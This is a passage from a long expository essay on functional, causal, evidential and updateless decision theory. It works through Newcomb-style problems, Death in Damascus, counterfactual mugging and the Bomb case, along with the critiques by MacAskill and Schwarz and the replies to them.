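Paying the driver once you are safe is like leaving the $1,000 once you can see the million. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the stories are framed, since the driver has saved your life and the predictor has only filled a box.

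They add that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if someone warned them in time, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box. These points show that it pays to be an agent that one-boxes. A defender of two-boxing can accept this and still hold that taking both boxes is the better act when the million is in plain view.

### Death in Damascus

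CDT gives a clear answer when the boxes are transparent, but it has trouble giving any answer in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that it is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by perfectly predicting where the man will be. If they are in the same city tomorrow, he dies.

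Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use this problem and several variants to argue for FDT. They value survival at $1,000 and charge $1 for the journey. (Yudkowsky and Soares use $1,000,000 and $1,000, which gives the same probabilities.)

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, $p$ is also the probability that Death will be in Damascus. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed when it compares staying with fleeing, so staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − $p$) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × $p$ − $1.

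Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that it will stay. Staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so it leans towards fleeing. It then notices this, becomes more confident that it will flee, and so expects to find Death in Aleppo. Now staying looks better, because whichever city the agent leans towards, the other one looks safer.

The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed a way out of the loop. The agent gradually becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act looks better, recalculates, and repeats this until its probabilities stop changing. They stop when the two acts are equally good:

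$$1{,}000(1-p)=1{,}000p-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.5005.$$

At the end of its deliberation, the agent gives staying a probability of 50.05% and fleeing 49.95%. Joyce holds that it may then do either. Arntzenius holds that CDT settles only what the agent should believe at this point, not what it should do. If the agent decides by a mental coin toss with these odds, and Death can predict the toss too, the agent will flee almost half the time and pay $1 to die in Aleppo.

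For an FDT agent, the output of its decision function determines both where it goes and where Death goes. The agent dies whether the output is "stay" or "flee", but fleeing also costs $1, so it stays. There is no loop, because the agent never supposes that its own plans could change while Death's stay the same.

An agent that is about to die anyway loses little by wasting a dollar, so the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a variant with much more at stake. Fleeing now costs nothing, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin, but not how the coin will land. Using the coin to choose a city raises the agent's chance of survival from zero to 50%.

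*Cheating Death in Damascus* shows that a CDT agent using Joyce's or Arntzenius's method refuses the coin. If the agent assigns probability $d$ to Death being in Damascus, it values staying at $1,000 × (1 − $d$) and fleeing at $1,000 × $d$, so it always values at least one option at $500 or more. It values tossing the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 wherever Death is. An FDT agent values both staying and fleeing at $0 and the coin at $499, so it buys the coin.

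The CDT agent knows that it will die without the coin and that the coin would give it an even chance of surviving. But it does not use this knowledge when it compares its acts, because it evaluates each city as though Death's location did not depend on its choice.

(Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same offer with their larger stakes and the journey still to be paid for. They value a coin toss at $500,500, but this should be $499,500, since half of the tosses send the agent to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. The CDT agent still refuses to pay $1 for the coin.)

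A causal decision theorist could reject Joyce's method and look for another. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a case that does not depend on it. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If it dies there, it gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which it values at $1,501. The payoffs in dollars are:

| The agent goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
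|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Going to either city is worth more than climbing Olympus, wherever Death is. In decision theory, this means that each city *dominates* Olympus, and no standard version of CDT allows an agent to choose a dominated act. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities, where it dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the cases in which Death is in the same place as the agent. These are worth 0 for each city and 500 for Olympus, so it climbs the mountain.

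Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance gives CDT any independent support. Aleppo dominates Olympus only if one holds Death's location fixed while varying the agent's, which is how CDT evaluates acts. If one defines dominance in FDT's way instead, an FDT agent never chooses a dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this, but it also means that dominance can't be used as an argument for FDT. The Olympus case adds a difference in results, since the FDT agent reliably gets $500 against this predictor and the CDT agent reliably gets nothing.

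### A letter about termites

EDT also does well in all three Damascus cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a problem called XOR blackmail to separate it from FDT. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains all this, and the agent receives it.

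An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean that there are no termites, and refusing would mean that there are. But whether there are termites does not depend on the agent's decision function. Let $t$ be the probability of termites. An agent that pays will receive the letter only when its house is free of termites, so in dollars it expects to lose

$$1{,}000{,}000\,t + 1{,}000\,(1-t).$$

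An agent that refuses expects to lose $1,000,000 × $t$, which is less. An FDT agent therefore refuses. (The paper also charges the paying agent $1,000 when there are termites, although no letter would arrive in that case. The conclusion is the same.)

A CDT agent also refuses, because paying would not get rid of any termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own preferences perfectly. Anyone who can arrange for an EDT agent's payments to coincide with good news can take its money.

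### Updating and choosing a policy

FDT's treatment of observations has a precedent in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent is a program that takes in all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. It represents the world as a set of other programs, some of which may call the agent's program or contain something logically equivalent to it. The agent assigns each of these world programs a probability at the start and never revises it. When an input arrives, the agent works out how each possible output would affect the way all these programs run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

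An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores more when its predictions are accurate. If the first ball is red, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so "4/9" is the best output in the cases where the agent receives this input. This output does not affect the cases where the first ball was white, so they do not change which output is best, and the agent gives the same answer as one that updates.

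The two kinds of agent choose differently when a predictor rewards someone for what they would have done after a different observation. Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the deal when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails. Nesov stipulates that the deal will never be repeated and that no parallel version of you gets the $10,000.

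Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. CDT and EDT agents have both conditioned on tails by then, so they refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamically inconsistent, because the same agents would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

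A UDT agent pays, because it still gives heads a probability of one half. The FDT formula leads to the same choice, because the agent chooses what its decision function outputs when it sees tails, and Omega's prediction in the heads case depends on that output. Omega does not have to be very accurate. On average, paying costs $50 and gains $50 for each percentage point it adds to the probability that Omega predicts payment, so the agent comes out ahead if paying raises that probability by more than one point.

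What a TDT agent should do is less clear. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula evaluates each output given the "rest of universe". If that includes the fact that the coin has landed tails, the agent refuses to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's answer "seems undefined".

UDT itself also changed. In the 2009 version, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. For each policy $f$, it computes

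$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the world runs through the history $E$ if the agent follows $f$, and $U(E)$ is the utility of that history. The agent finds the best policy before it looks at its input, and then does whatever that policy assigns to the input.

With transparent boxes this makes no difference. The two observations and two acts give four policies:

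| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The best policy is the one that an FDT agent reaches by considering each observation separately.

Copies of an agent can fail to coordinate when each chooses an action only for what it observes. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each must answer A or B, and both win $10 only if their answers differ. The copy that sees 1 has no reason to prefer either answer if it thinks the other copy is equally likely to say A or B. It might break the tie by choosing A, but the other copy would reason the same way and also choose A. If each copy instead compares whole policies, which assign an answer to each number, it finds that "A on 1, B on 2" wins. The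 reverse policy also wins, but both copies break this tie the same way, so they follow the same policy and give different answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies too, and use single acts only to keep the explanation simple. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The theories then compare as follows:

| Theory | What the agent sets | How it uses an observation | Asked for $100 after tails |
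|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its physical act | Conditions on it | Refuses |
| TDT | The output of its computation | Conditions on what it knows | Unclear |
| FDT, 2017 formula | The output of its decision function on that observation | Uses it to pick the node to set | Pays |
| UDT, later version | Its whole policy | Looks up the action in the policy | Pays |

Choosing a policy and supposing that a function has a different output are separate ideas, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats them as two advances. FDT in its preferred form uses both, but an objection to one need not count against the other.

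A drawback of never updating is that the agent depends heavily on its initial probabilities. A reader's comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If the probability of meeting No-mega is $r$ and the probability of meeting Omega is 1 − $r$, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − $r$), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × $r$. Paying is better only if $r$ is below about 33%. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it has met Omega, but an updateless agent will keep acting on its initial probabilities even if they were badly wrong.

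### The graph that FDT takes as given

All of these calculations started from a graph that someone had already drawn. Like TDT, FDT includes no general method for drawing one.

Yudkowsky and Soares first consider doing without the graph. They would then need an operation that takes any mathematical statement and revises the agent's probabilities as though it were true. For example, it would have to give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would have if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operation, so they require the graph as an input.

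CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl showed how to infer causes from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for logical dependence when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are also unsure whether Pearl's kind of graph can represent logical dependence properly. In UDT, the same gap lies in the agent's "mathematical intuition". Wei Dai assumes that this intuition supplies the likely consequences of each output, but he leaves open how it would work.

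The agent might try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, one that returns the other answer. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this does not help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. To get the right answer, the agent would still have to suppose that the predictor responded as if the actual function behaved like the replacement, which is the same impossible supposition.

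*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. The definition of subjunctive dependence covers only systems that compute the same function, but most predictors would run only an approximation of the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account. This is good evidence that workable rules of thumb exist. But a rule of thumb is not enough to program an FDT agent, which cannot compare outputs until it has the graph.

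## Objections to treating a prediction as dependent on the choice

Even if an FDT agent had a complete graph of what depends on what, critics could object to the arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction in two ways. They could say that no fact in the world corresponds to the arrow, or that, even if one does, the agent shouldn't act on it after the predictor has finished its work. The philosophers William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), make both objections. Schwarz's piece grew out of a referee report he wrote for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper.

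### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill doubts that physics settles which function a system computes. His argument runs:

1. An FDT agent takes one box only if the forecast depends on the agent's own decision function, for instance because the predictor computes the same function.
2. Which function a physical system computes depends on how one reads its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing physical makes one reading the correct one.
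4. So FDT recommends one box on some readings and two on others, and nothing decides between them.

MacAskill supports the second premise with the example of a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the answer, which is a different function. But if people in that country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both machines compute the same sum in different notations. He thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

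The minus sign alone does little to weaken FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and that they take no position on whether such objects exist. An FDT agent needs to know how the contents of box B vary with its choice. Anyone who knows one calculator's display can work out the other's, whatever the sign means. Similarly, a predictor might run a simulation with the labels "one box" and "two boxes" swapped. A reliable predictor must allow for the swap when it fills the box, so one-boxers still find the million.

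MacAskill's worry about mappings is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if one can map its states onto the algorithm's states, and such mappings are easy to find. Some process in the US economy might happen to map onto the agent's algorithm. If so, an agent imagining a different output would also have to imagine a different economy, and the economic difference could matter far more than the money in the boxes.

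Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who had commented on a draft, replied under MacAskill's essay. He agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks other theories need such an account too. For example, anyone who believes that suffering consists of certain computations needs to know which computations a brain is running. He also suggests that judgements about dependence could be subjective, like a Bayesian's starting probabilities. They would then not need a physical fact to settle them, but two FDT agents with the same evidence might choose differently without either making a mistake.

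One could also ignore any mapping that takes as much work to apply as the algorithm takes to run, since nobody could use it to make a forecast. That would probably exclude the economy, but the suggestion is not yet a definition.

### From a crude cue to a model of the agent

A predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and it can do this without examining the agent's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor uses only where the agent comes from. A predictor could also use the agent's past choices. Neither predictor runs or represents the agent's decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. But MacAskill argues that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. If so, FDT gives the wrong answer in most versions of the problem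 that motivated it.

Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases. He separates problems in which the choice is only evidence about the forecast from problems in which the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. The predictor that looks only at a coloured dot is an example of the first kind, and two-boxing against it seems right. Yudkowsky's friends who took one box but chose vanilla ice cream drew the same distinction, which is weak evidence against the claim that one-boxers don't care how the predictor makes its forecast.

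He adds that a prediction based on a crude cue may still depend somewhat on your choice. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shapes how they reason about Newcomb's problem. If you are one of them and we imagine your reasoning ending differently, we must imagine theirs ending differently too, which would change the predictor's statistics about Scots. A 10% shift might still be too small to change the forecast.

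MacAskill also objects to how FDT distinguishes predictions from other correlations. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also, by a blind process, causes money to be in box B. An FDT agent treats this like the gene in the chewing-gum case and takes both boxes. If a person instead looks for the condition and puts the money in when it is there, MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing, because someone is now making a prediction. But there could be a series of such people, each understanding slightly less of what they are doing. Somewhere in the series a tiny change must reverse the recommendation, which he finds implausible.

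Adding a person to the scenario should not by itself change an FDT agent's choice. The choice should depend on whether the forecast would have changed had the agent's reasoning ended differently. If someone pays out whenever a blood test is positive, the test result would have been the same whatever the agent concluded.

Demski points out that every theory based on expected value has such switching points. Let $d$ be the amount by which the probability of a full box rises when the agent sets its output to "one box" instead of "two boxes". The advantage of one-boxing is then

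$$1{,}000{,}000\,d - 1{,}000$$

dollars, which changes sign at $d$ = 0.001. At 0.0011 one-boxing is better by $100, and at 0.0009 it is worse by $100. The recommended act changes suddenly, but close to the switching point it hardly matters which act the agent chooses. CDT has the same feature when an agent is unsure whether its act causes some benefit.

This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a predictor's mistakes weaken dependence, but they define dependence only for systems that compute the same function. On a strict reading of that definition, $d$ would jump from 0 to 0.98 once a predictor with 99% accuracy qualified, and the objection would stand. Yudkowsky's arrow in TDT for forecasts that are only probable allows for degrees, but he had no general rule for how strong to make it.

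### The bomb in the left box

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that the prediction depends on your choice. He imagines that you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, predicted your choice by simulating you. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the only person left in the universe, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

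MacAskill does not put a price on the death, so let it be the equivalent of losing $L$ dollars. If you are someone who would take Left on seeing the bomb, you burn only if the predictor has made a mistake. Before she acts, the expected losses are

$$\text{Left: } \frac{L}{10^{24}},\qquad\qquad \text{Right: about } \$100.$$

If $L$ is $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for death in their own examples, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $10^{-18}$ dollars, and it is the better policy unless $L$ is more than $10^{26}$ dollars. Once you can see the bomb, however, taking Left costs you $L$ for certain, while taking Right still costs $100. CDT and EDT agents take Right, and an FDT agent takes Left.

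MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know what state the world is in and what each act will give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. Under this principle, you should pay the $100 because you know where the bomb is. A Bayesian might object that nobody is ever completely certain of the state of the world or the payoffs, but MacAskill thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

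Demski rejects the principle. He judges a choice by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's failure rate. On this view, someone who takes Left and finds a bomb there is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. He adds that a decision problem should include an explanation of how agents come to face it, and that almost no agent who would take Left ever faces this one.

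MacAskill replies that judging by prior probabilities leads to absurd results. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Your prior favours avocado, but you should eat the hummus. This reply fails because a policy can depend on what you learn. "Eat whichever I turn out to prefer" has a higher expected value under the prior than "eat avocado".

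The comparison with the gambler is also weak, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while you can still pay $100 to walk away. The comparison explains why it was good to be someone who would take Left, which MacAskill can accept, but not why you should take Left now.

A comment under the essay points out that the case is also ambiguous. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, the forecast didn't depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb. An updateless agent can then take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. The objection works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb, but then, when you see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulated person or the real one.

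If you care about the real person, whether or not that person is you, you have a reason to take Left, because if you are the simulation, that choice keeps the bomb out of the box. If you care only about yourself, you should take Right, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses and a real person who takes Left burns. UDT cannot represent this selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me". The commenter accepts that this is a limitation if the theory is meant for humans.

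According to another comment, you are more likely to be wrong about the predictor than to have witnessed such a rare mistake. Let $u$ be the probability that whoever prepared the boxes would have planted a bomb regardless of any forecast. The policy of taking Left then costs about $u \times L$. If $L$ is $1,000,000, even an FDT agent should take Right when $u$ is above 1 in 10,000. MacAskill can stipulate that you have no such doubts, but then our intuitions are about someone with a degree of confidence that no real person has had, which makes them less reliable as evidence.

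People still argue about the case. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT against it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Bentham's Bulldog, calls the theory's apparent recommendations extremely implausible.

### Schwarz on verdicts that look wrong

In a less violent example from Schwarz, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You know you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is not one of your options.

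Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat to do $1,000,000 of damage. If the chance of this mistake is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. Above 0.1%, it pays. (They give 0.011% as an error rate at which it pays, but this should be 0.11%, which makes the average cost of refusing $1,100.) With Schwarz's demand for $1 and the same damage, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. When a reader raised this point, Schwarz answered that a blackmailer this accurate is still possible, and that refusing to pay would still be wrong.

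Schwarz developed another reader's suggestion into a case that involves no disaster. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid $20 rather than $10 only because she had read about FDT, worked out that it would tell him to return the $9, and found this amusing. If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that he ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he refuses, so he gives her $9 of his own money. The case has the same structure as the transparent-box problem, but there is no large sum to make Fred's choice look sensible.

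In his most unusual example, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having them.

Suppose that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life 40 and a good life 100. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent's father faced the same choice and used the same decision function. An FDT agent values having children at 40 and not having them at 100 × (1 − $r$), so it has them if $r$ is above 0.6. A CDT agent takes its existence as given, has no children, and gets 100.

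One reader objected that the father cannot have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on it in the same way, and so on back through every generation. Schwarz replied that the child only needs reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. According to another comment, the comparison with CDT is uneven because the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed a different theory. If both father and child follow CDT and $r$ is 0.8, the child exists 20% of the time, and the average payoff is 20 instead of 40.

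Schwarz does not think these examples prove that FDT is wrong. He says that he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is rational, and that neither side can establish its view from premises the other accepts.

### Schwarz on what the theory leaves undefined

Schwarz also objects that FDT does not yet determine what an agent should do. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returned something it does not return, and he sees three problems with this.

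Mathematicians ordinarily suppose a falsehood in order to derive a contradiction from it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and conclude that there isn't one. But everything follows from a contradiction. If an FDT agent supposed in this way that its algorithm gave an output it doesn't actually give, the agent could conclude both that box B was empty and that the box held a million dollars.

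The supposition may also make the agent's probabilities incoherent. While making it, the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have the supposed output. The agent is then certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which violates the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts that they can, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

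Lastly, it is unclear how much else should change when the agent supposes that its decision function gives a different answer. Suppose the function gives one answer to problem P and another to problem Q. If the agent supposes a different answer to P, the answer to Q might change too. The agent might then choose an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in Q.

Demski's comments address the second problem by citing logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. The method does not require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. However, he says that it has so far produced only something close to EDT's way of comparing acts. He also notes that UDT can handle many of the disputed cases, including Bomb, without impossible suppositions, by comparing policies in a one-player game.

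Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT involves impossible suppositions too. In a deterministic world a CDT agent can take only one act, but it still imagines taking others while holding the prediction fixed. Schwarz denies that this supposition is impossible. He says we can suppose that you took one box, that your decision function also returned "one box", and that the predictor made a mistake. He is right about a human facing a fallible predictor, but not about the listing with `forecast` and `choice`, where both lines call the same deterministic program and the predictor cannot be mistaken.

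He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here". This is an ordinary supposition, because such agents could exist. It seems to give the right result in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor would have examined a different kind of agent and made a different forecast. It works less well for twins who came to reason alike independently, because if I had been a different kind of agent, my twin would presumably have been the same.

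One can object both that FDT gives wrong verdicts and that it is too poorly defined to give definite ones, because the verdicts could be wrong however the definition is completed. Any version of FDT that makes an agent leave the $1,000 when it can see the million will probably also make it take the box with the bomb, because the two problems have the same structure. MacAskill takes this view, and thinks further work might settle when one process depends on another, but that FDT in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

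### Whether FDT agents end up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case mainly on results, so it matters how one measures results. They accept that no theory does best in every problem, because someone could pay a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who always picks the alphabetically first option. They therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards one-boxers however they reach their decision.

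A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describes a difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses, but a CDT agent might not. The punishment depends only on what the player does, so the problem seems to meet the definition, yet it is rigged against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent, but they do not know how to make this translation in general.

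Schwarz thinks the word "depends" begs the question. A defender of EDT will read it as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot affect. FDT does better than both only if "depends" means roughly what it means in FDT.

MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which acts are right with the question of which procedure an agent would do best to follow. In chess, checkmate decides the winner, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right. The best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings, and it would not be FDT in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

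Demski replies with a more exact test. One draws the problem as a tree of chance events and choices, and finds the policy with the highest expected payoff from the start. A tree of this kind cannot represent a reward for using a particular theory, so the unfair problems drop out. UDT agents do best on this test by definition. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. The two tests favour different acts:

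| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Bomb visible in Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy before the forecast | One box | One box | Left |
| Best act given what the boxes hold | Both boxes | Both boxes | Right |

Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by simulation in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of Cooperators, Defectors and FDT agents. Cooperators always cooperate, and Defectors, who stand in for CDT agents, always defect. Before each game, a player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates only when the signal indicates that its opponent is another FDT agent.

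In each generation, the program pairs the players at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, favouring those with high payoffs, removes 1%, favouring those with low payoffs, and gives another 0.1% a random new type. In the first generation, the average payoffs were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate even when Defectors had a large majority at the start, but in that case it took longer and required the random changes of type. When the signal was correct 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and so had no advantage. They began to take over when it was correct about 65% of the time.

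The second game is the transparent-box problem. If the predictor's accuracy is $p$, the large reward is $H$ and the small one is $S$, Topper's FDT agents take one box when

$$pH+(1-p)S>(1-p)(H+S)+pS,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{S}{H}<2-\frac{1}{p}.$$

When the condition for taking one box isn't met, FDT agents take both, as CDT agents do, and the two types do equally well. With rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and 99% accuracy, FDT agents quickly took over. Topper then ran six trials with random rewards and random accuracy between 50% and 100%, and FDT agents quickly dominated in three. This is about what one would expect, since the condition holds about 61% of the time if the rewards are two independent draws sorted by size.

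These results are sound, but they settle less than Topper hopes. Evolution selects for high average payoffs across everyone who plays, which is the measure that favours FDT. Schwarz had already accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on such averages, but he claims that this is the wrong way to judge a decision theory.

The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out an obvious competitor that sends the FDT signal but always defects. Against FDT agents, this impostor would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 6.7 for a real FDT agent. If it were rare in the first generation, it would average 7.8 overall and do better than every other type. FDT agents could trust the signal less as impostors spread, but they would then lose some of the benefit of cooperating. Their advantage here depends on other players being able to recognise how they reason.

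### One-boxing without FDT

Some philosophers have tried to keep the benefits of FDT without its account of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares list Wolfgang Spohn among those with similar ideas. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

An ordinary causal graph for a decision represents the act as a free choice with no causes. Spohn adds a node for the agent's own decision situation, the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce the act, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. In Newcomb's problem, this situation causes both the act and the forecast. An agent that takes this into account can see that being settled on one-boxing causally leads to finding the million. This works only if what the predictor detects already exists when it makes the forecast. A defender of two-boxing will answer that the agent can still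 change its mind in front of the boxes.

MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act, even though, because other people can often tell what you are like, it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski replies that evaluating acts, characters and rules separately does not answer the case for FDT. In his view, the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should select the best actions.

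Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent proud enough to ruin a blackmailer, even when this harms the agent too, is a poor target for blackmail. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A twin who cares about both sentences equally should stay silent. Their total is then 2 years if the other twin is silent and 10 if she confesses, whereas confessing makes it 10 either way. A reader objected that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and its methods. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he accepts because such problems hardly ever arise.

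*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the practical recommendations of theories like FDT but gives a different reason for them. On this view, someone who takes the box with the bomb is cooperating with their past self, and decision theory does not have to explain why.

None of these proposals fully replaces the dependence that FDT posits between agents with no causal connection. Spohn's graph has a causal route to the forecast because the predictor examined the agent. But two civilisations at opposite ends of the universe might arrive at the same decision function independently, with no causal route between them. To cooperate for FDT's reasons, each would have to suppose that the function they both compute had returned a different output.

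## What would happen if a fixed program returned something else

An FDT agent has to suppose that a function returns something it does not, whether the agent is cooperating with a distant civilisation or choosing between boxes. If `agent()` in the listing with `forecast` and `choice` returns "one box", then the statement "`agent()` returns 'two boxes'" is false in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5, because the function has no input and no randomness.

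Suppositions about the weather are different, because nothing in logic stops last Wednesday from having been sunny. But someone who knows what `agent()` returns, and supposes that it returns something else, has accepted a contradiction, from which, as Schwarz objected, everything follows. For example:

1. The output is "one box".
2. So either the output is "one box" or box B holds a billion dollars.
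3. But the output is not "one box".
4. So box B holds a billion dollars.

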